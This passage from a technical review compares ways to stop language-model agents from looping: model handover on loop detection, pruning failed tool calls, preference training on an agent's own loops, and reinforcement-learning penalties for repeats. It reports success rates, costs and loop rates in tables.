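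Yu and colleagues tested a harness that switches models when it detects a loop. Jev, the fast model that chooses from a list of permitted actions, controls the agent by default. If Jev proposes an action that the agent has already executed twice in the same observed state, the harness discards the proposal and gives control to a language model. This model takes up to two actions, reading the result of each, and then Jev resumes control.

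In the tomato task, Jev was about to examine the microwave for the third time in the same state. The language model opened the microwave and took out the tomato. Jev then resumed and finished the task at step 34. Without help, it reached the 100-step limit.

Yu and colleagues also tested two fixes that only prevent repetition. One takes Jev's highest-scoring action that is still below the repetition threshold. The other removes the repeated actions from the list and queries Jev again. The table gives success rates, with the last two rows averaged over seven language models.

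| Controller | Household | Map navigation | Cooking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev alone | 77.6% | 39.0% | 54.0% |
| Jev, next-best action | 88.8% | 62.0% | 66.0% |
| Jev, second query | 82.8% | 62.0% | 66.0% |
| Jev with handover | 98.6% | 99.1% | 84.1% |
| Language model throughout | 98.8% | 99.7% | 94.3% |

Here, preventing repeats did raise the success rate, by 5 to 23 percentage points, possibly because the list of permitted actions is short. If Jev can't examine the microwave again, it may well choose something useful next, such as opening it. A coding agent, however, can replace a blocked command with many others that are no better.

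But preventing repeats was not enough. In map navigation, the two simple fixes reduced executions beyond the threshold from 5,462 to 42 and 37, but both left success at 62%. Handover to DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash allowed 282 such executions but reached 97% success, because the agent had help choosing the next action.

Handing over to a language model at random was less effective than doing so when the loop detector found a loop. In a test with the model GLM-5.3, Yu and colleagues set the random handovers to use about as many language-model actions as the detector did. The success rate in map navigation was 74% with random handovers and 99% with the detector. In cooking, it was 75% with random handovers and 86% with the detector. Random handovers lasted one action, while the detector's lasted up to two, so timing alone may not explain the difference.

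This detector's false alarms do little harm, because an unnecessary handover only means that a slower model takes two actions. On its own, Jev crossed the repetition threshold in 44 household tasks and still completed 14 of them, so ending runs at that threshold would have lost those successes.

With handover to DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a household task cost $0.0074 on average, the same as with Jev alone, because the runs were much shorter. With handover to GPT-6-Astra, it cost $0.053, compared with $0.46 when GPT-6-Astra controlled the agent throughout.

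In the cooking games, getting out of a loop didn't guarantee success. On its own, Jev reached the step limit in 43 of 100 games and lost three by doing something irreversible, such as ruining an ingredient. Taking the next-best action reduced the games at the limit to 21 but increased the losses to 13. With DeepSeek's help, Jev reached the limit in 2 games and lost 11. Some agents that had been stuck now got far enough to make a fatal mistake, and a detector that waits for repetition acts too late to prevent one.

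### Removing failed calls and trying again

Zhang and colleagues' PruneTIR reacts to error messages and doesn't check whether calls are identical. When the model fixes an error, the harness deletes the failed attempts and keeps the successful call. If the error persists for two more turns, the harness discards the attempts and samples again. If an error triggers resampling twice in a row, the harness tells the model to continue without the Python interpreter for the time being.

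This combination raised accuracy for all three models on all three problem sets, by 1.2 to 10.6 percentage points, and usually lowered the number of calls. On the 2024 competition problems, for example, Qwen3-8B's accuracy rose from 62.1% to 72.7%, while its average number of calls fell from 7.7 to 4.2.

The limit of two turns sometimes forces the model to start a new solution when another turn would have corrected the old one. Zhang and colleagues say this is why the average number of calls rose slightly in two cases, for example from 4.0 to 4.4 for Qwen3-14B on the 2025 problems.

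PruneTIR worked where the duplicate blocker didn't because it returns to an earlier point and samples at a temperature of 1.0, so the next attempt is likely to differ. The blocker leaves the agent in the same situation with one call forbidden. Suspending the tool also gives the model another way to finish, because it can often solve a mathematics problem without Python, whereas an agent that has to write a file can't do so without a tool.

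PruneTIR's savings in tokens are less certain than its savings in calls. Zhang and colleagues report that Qwen3-8B's working context shrank from 11,500 to 9,500 tokens, but the lower figure excludes the deleted attempts, which also cost money.

### Training on the agent's own loops

Training could make the model less likely to start a loop, whereas a run-time fix has to catch every loop as it happens. DeLoop, a training method by Chen and colleagues, builds its training examples from the agent's own runs, without checking whether those runs succeeded. The server-counting run provides one example.

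1. The agent works on a training task, and the harness records every call and result.
2. A program finds a looping action. The agent has searched from row 3, column 0 and got the same cell as before.
3. The program looks further along the same run for the first action that is neither a looping action nor the same call. Here, the agent eventually marks the server at row 3, column 0 as visited.
4. The program stores the history just before the repeated search, with the search as the rejected action and the marking as the preferred one.
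5. Training makes the preferred action more likely relative to the rejected one, given that history.

If the agent never escapes a loop, there is no preferred action, so the program stores nothing. Chen and colleagues used 8,000 pairs for Qwen3-8B, and 82.6% of them came from runs that failed.

The training step is direct preference optimisation. Let $x$ be the history, $y^+$ the preferred action, $y^-$ the rejected one, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the original model and $\pi_\theta$ the model in training. The loss for one pair is

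$$L = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right]\right),$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ and $\beta$ is a constant, here 0.05. The loss falls as the preferred action gains probability relative to the rejected one. It can fall even if both become less likely, which is what happened. In one training run, the average log-probability of the preferred actions went from −44.0 to −51.1, while that of the looping actions went from −40.6 to −132.6. The model mostly learned what to avoid.

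The preferred and rejected actions in each pair both contributed. When Chen and colleagues trained the model only to imitate the preferred actions, 37.7% of runs still contained a loop. When they kept the rejected actions but replaced each preferred action with a random action from the same history, 41.9% of runs contained one.

The table shows the results with summarised histories, before and after training each model on its own pairs.

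| Model | Runs with a loop | Steps per task | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 57.3% → 6.1% | 15.0 → 4.7 | 25.1% → 25.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43.7% → 2.0% | 17.5 → 5.7 | 17.8% → 19.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 54.7% → 26.0% | 19.2 → 15.0 | 49.7% → 55.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 42.9% → 12.3% | 15.3 → 8.2 | 45.1% → 52.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 38.5% → 12.9% | 13.5 → 8.8 | 37.7% → 44.8% |

Training reduced looping most in the two models whose success rates rose least, while the other three gained 5.6 to 7.2 percentage points. Qwen3-8B used fewer tokens on both failed and successful tasks after training, with tokens per task down by 47%. Training also raised Qwen3-32B's success rate from 46.3% to 51.3% when the model had its full history, so it did more than repair the damage from summarising.

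### What the trained agents do instead

An agent can avoid loops by choosing better actions or by doing less. Chen and colleagues put this as an inequality. Suppose that every action the agent takes after its first summary has at least a probability $\delta$ of being a looping action, given what the agent can see. If the agent averages at most $\varepsilon$ looping actions per run, its average number of such actions $W$ must satisfy

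$$E[W] \le \varepsilon / \delta.$$

For example, if $\delta = 0.1$, an agent that averages at most 0.2 looping actions can take only two actions after the summary. To take more actions without exceeding that average, it has to get better at recognising which calls it has already made.

Qwen3-8B seems to have improved partly through shorter runs and partly by repeating calls more selectively. Between steps 6 and 10, looping actions fell from 22.3% to 4.1% of all actions, which shorter runs alone wouldn't explain. The share of its repeated calls that returned something new rose from 29.9% to 69.8%.

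But the trained agent also gave its final answer much sooner. Chen and colleagues stopped runs at 250 points where the untrained agent had looped and asked each version of the model for its next action. Training lowered the share of repeats from 15.6% to 6.0% and raised the share of final answers from 3.6% to 24.0%. The action that had ended the loop in the original run became no more common.

On 164 of the 300 tasks, the trained agent answered within an average of four steps. It solved 30.1% of its runs on these tasks, averaging 2.7 steps, and the untrained agent solved the same share, averaging 13.0. Training saved about ten steps, but the equal success rates suggest that the model could not have solved many more of these tasks even without its loops.

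A low loop rate can be misleading. When Qwen3-8B was trained with a learning rate about four times as high, only 0.7% of its runs contained a loop, but the agent took an average of 1.6 steps and its success rate dropped to 19.3%.

Success can also rise while the loops remain. Chen and colleagues made more pairs from household and command-line tasks. When they trained on these together with the CodeGym pairs, the success rate was 30.3% and 10.1% of runs contained a loop. When they trained on the new pairs alone, the success rate was 31.3%, but 55.3% of runs still contained a loop. The new pairs evidently taught the model something useful that had little to do with looping on CodeGym.

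The mixed training reduced loops in four other environments, but success changed by only −2.0 to +1.6 percentage points. Avoiding repetition helps little if an agent can't do the task at all. In the simulated science experiments, for instance, the loop rate fell from 96.5% to 83.5%, and the success rate fell from 3.5% to 1.5%.

Qwen3-14B's gain may not come mainly from looping less either. When the researchers trained it on Qwen3-8B's pairs, its loop rate fell to 9.3%, lower than with its own pairs, but its success rate was 44.3%, slightly below its rate before training. The better recoveries in Qwen3-14B's own runs may explain why its own pairs led to a higher success rate, although the two sets of pairs also differed in size.

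### Charging for repeats in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning can discourage loops without examples of preferred actions. Chen and colleagues used GRPO, which samples a group of responses to the same prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. They subtracted a penalty from a response's score for every looping action.

| Training of Qwen3-8B | Runs with a loop | Success | Steps per task | Tokens per task |
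|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.3% | 25.1% | 15.0 | 23,900 |
| Penalty for each looping action | 15.0% | 24.7% | 6.4 | 13,400 |
| One loop-based reward per run | 47.3% | 25.3% | 13.5 | 21,800 |
| DeLoop's pairs | 6.1% | 25.9% | 4.7 | 12,700 |

The penalty for each action worked nearly as well as the pairs, but neither clearly affected success. At the points where the untrained agent had looped, the model trained with the penalty gave a final answer 26.0% of the time, about as often as the DeLoop model. A single reward for the whole run was far less effective, probably because it doesn't identify which action was the mistake.

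CARE-PO also penalizes repeated calls during training, but it compares only the tool and its arguments. In the price-list example, it would penalize the second exchange-rate request, which succeeded after a dropped connection. Chen and colleagues' penalty would not apply, because the result was different. A penalty that ignores results could make models even more reluctant to retry after a transient error. Ye and colleagues do report that their training reduced tool calls.

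The work on pigeonholing instead uses reinforcement learning with planted errors. The model trains with a wrong answer already in its context, so it must give a different answer to earn the reward for a correct one. This targets copying directly, but it is less clear that it would help an agent that has stopped copying and cannot find a better action, as in Gumaan's trial of a decoder ban.

### Learning to act as if the history were short

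Wan and colleagues found that agents often scored higher with a shorter history. Their method, Context Preference Learning, uses this finding to build training pairs, again without checking whether the agent succeeded. At each step, the model chooses one action after reading the full history and another after reading only its most recent part. The harness executes the action from the full history, so the run continues with what is presumably the worse choice. If the two actions differ, the one from the short history is marked as preferred. Training then uses the short history as the input for both actions.

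The table gives average scores over eight environments for the same ways of keeping the history as before, plus one that adds a summary whenever the harness clears old rounds.

| History | Qwen3-8B before | Qwen3-8B after | Llama-3.1-8B before | Llama-3.1-8B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 54.4 | 59.0 | 48.3 | 47.9 |
| Windowed | 64.9 | 67.4 | 58.6 | 58.7 |
| Periodically cleared | 68.9 | 72.5 | 59.2 | 59.8 |
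| Cleared with a summary | 68.8 | 70.8 | 57.9 | 58.3 |

Wan and colleagues' method improved Qwen3-8B by 2.0 to 4.6 points and made almost no difference to Llama-3.1-8B. Even for Qwen3-8B, clearing the history helped more than training did.

The method assumes the action from the short history is better, which won't always be true. With a full history, Qwen3-8B's score in the online shop rose from 23.3 to 40.5 after training, but its household score fell from 61.0 to 59.5. Household tasks depend on earlier discoveries, so training the agent to prefer short-history actions could teach it to ignore useful information.

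### Average savings and the longest runs

A fix can lower the average number of calls without shortening the longest runs. The table lists the main changes in success and average resource use for each trial, along with what was reported about long runs.

| Fix and setting | Success | Mean cost | Evidence on long runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warnings and resampling, coding | 40.2% → 38.4% | not compared | fewer long sequences of one command |
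| Duplicate blocker, Qwen3-8B | 25.1% → 25.3% | 4% more tokens | means only |
| Plain reminders, coding | 37% → 39% | no clear change | token totals only |
| Handover to DeepSeek, cooking | 54% → 83% | 36% more money | runs at the limit, 43% → 2% |
| Pruning, Qwen3-8B | 62.1% → 72.7% | 45% fewer calls | mean calls in the main results |
| DeLoop, Qwen3-8B | 25.1% → 25.9% | 47% fewer tokens | means and loop rates by step |
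| DeLoop, Qwen3-32B | 37.7% → 44.8% | 29% fewer tokens | means only |

Neither Chen and colleagues nor Yu and colleagues report P95 or P99 for calls or cost, so the effect of their fixes on the upper percentiles is largely unmeasured. The handover trial comes closest to measuring it, because it gives the number of runs that reached the step limit. In cooking, 43 of Jev's 100 games without help ran out of steps, so P95 was at least 100 steps. With DeepSeek's help only two did, so P95 fell below 100, but P99 was still at least 100. Part of that improvement comes from games that ended early because the agent had ruined an ingredient. Map navigation gives cleaner evidence because the agent completed all 100 tasks with help from GPT-6-Astra, so the limit no longer prevents P99 from being measured.

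The means for DeLoop are compatible with a long tail of runs. After training, Qwen3-8B used an average of 5.5 rounds per task, with a limit of 30. The average could have been that low even if 15% of runs had reached the limit, provided that the other runs ended almost at once. P95 could therefore have stayed at 30.

The loop rates by step suggest that some trained agents still get badly stuck. After training, looping actions, which return nothing new, made up only 0.8% of the first five steps. In runs that lasted long enough, they made up 25.7% of steps 16 to 20, compared with 42.8% for the untrained model. Training also greatly reduced the number of long runs.
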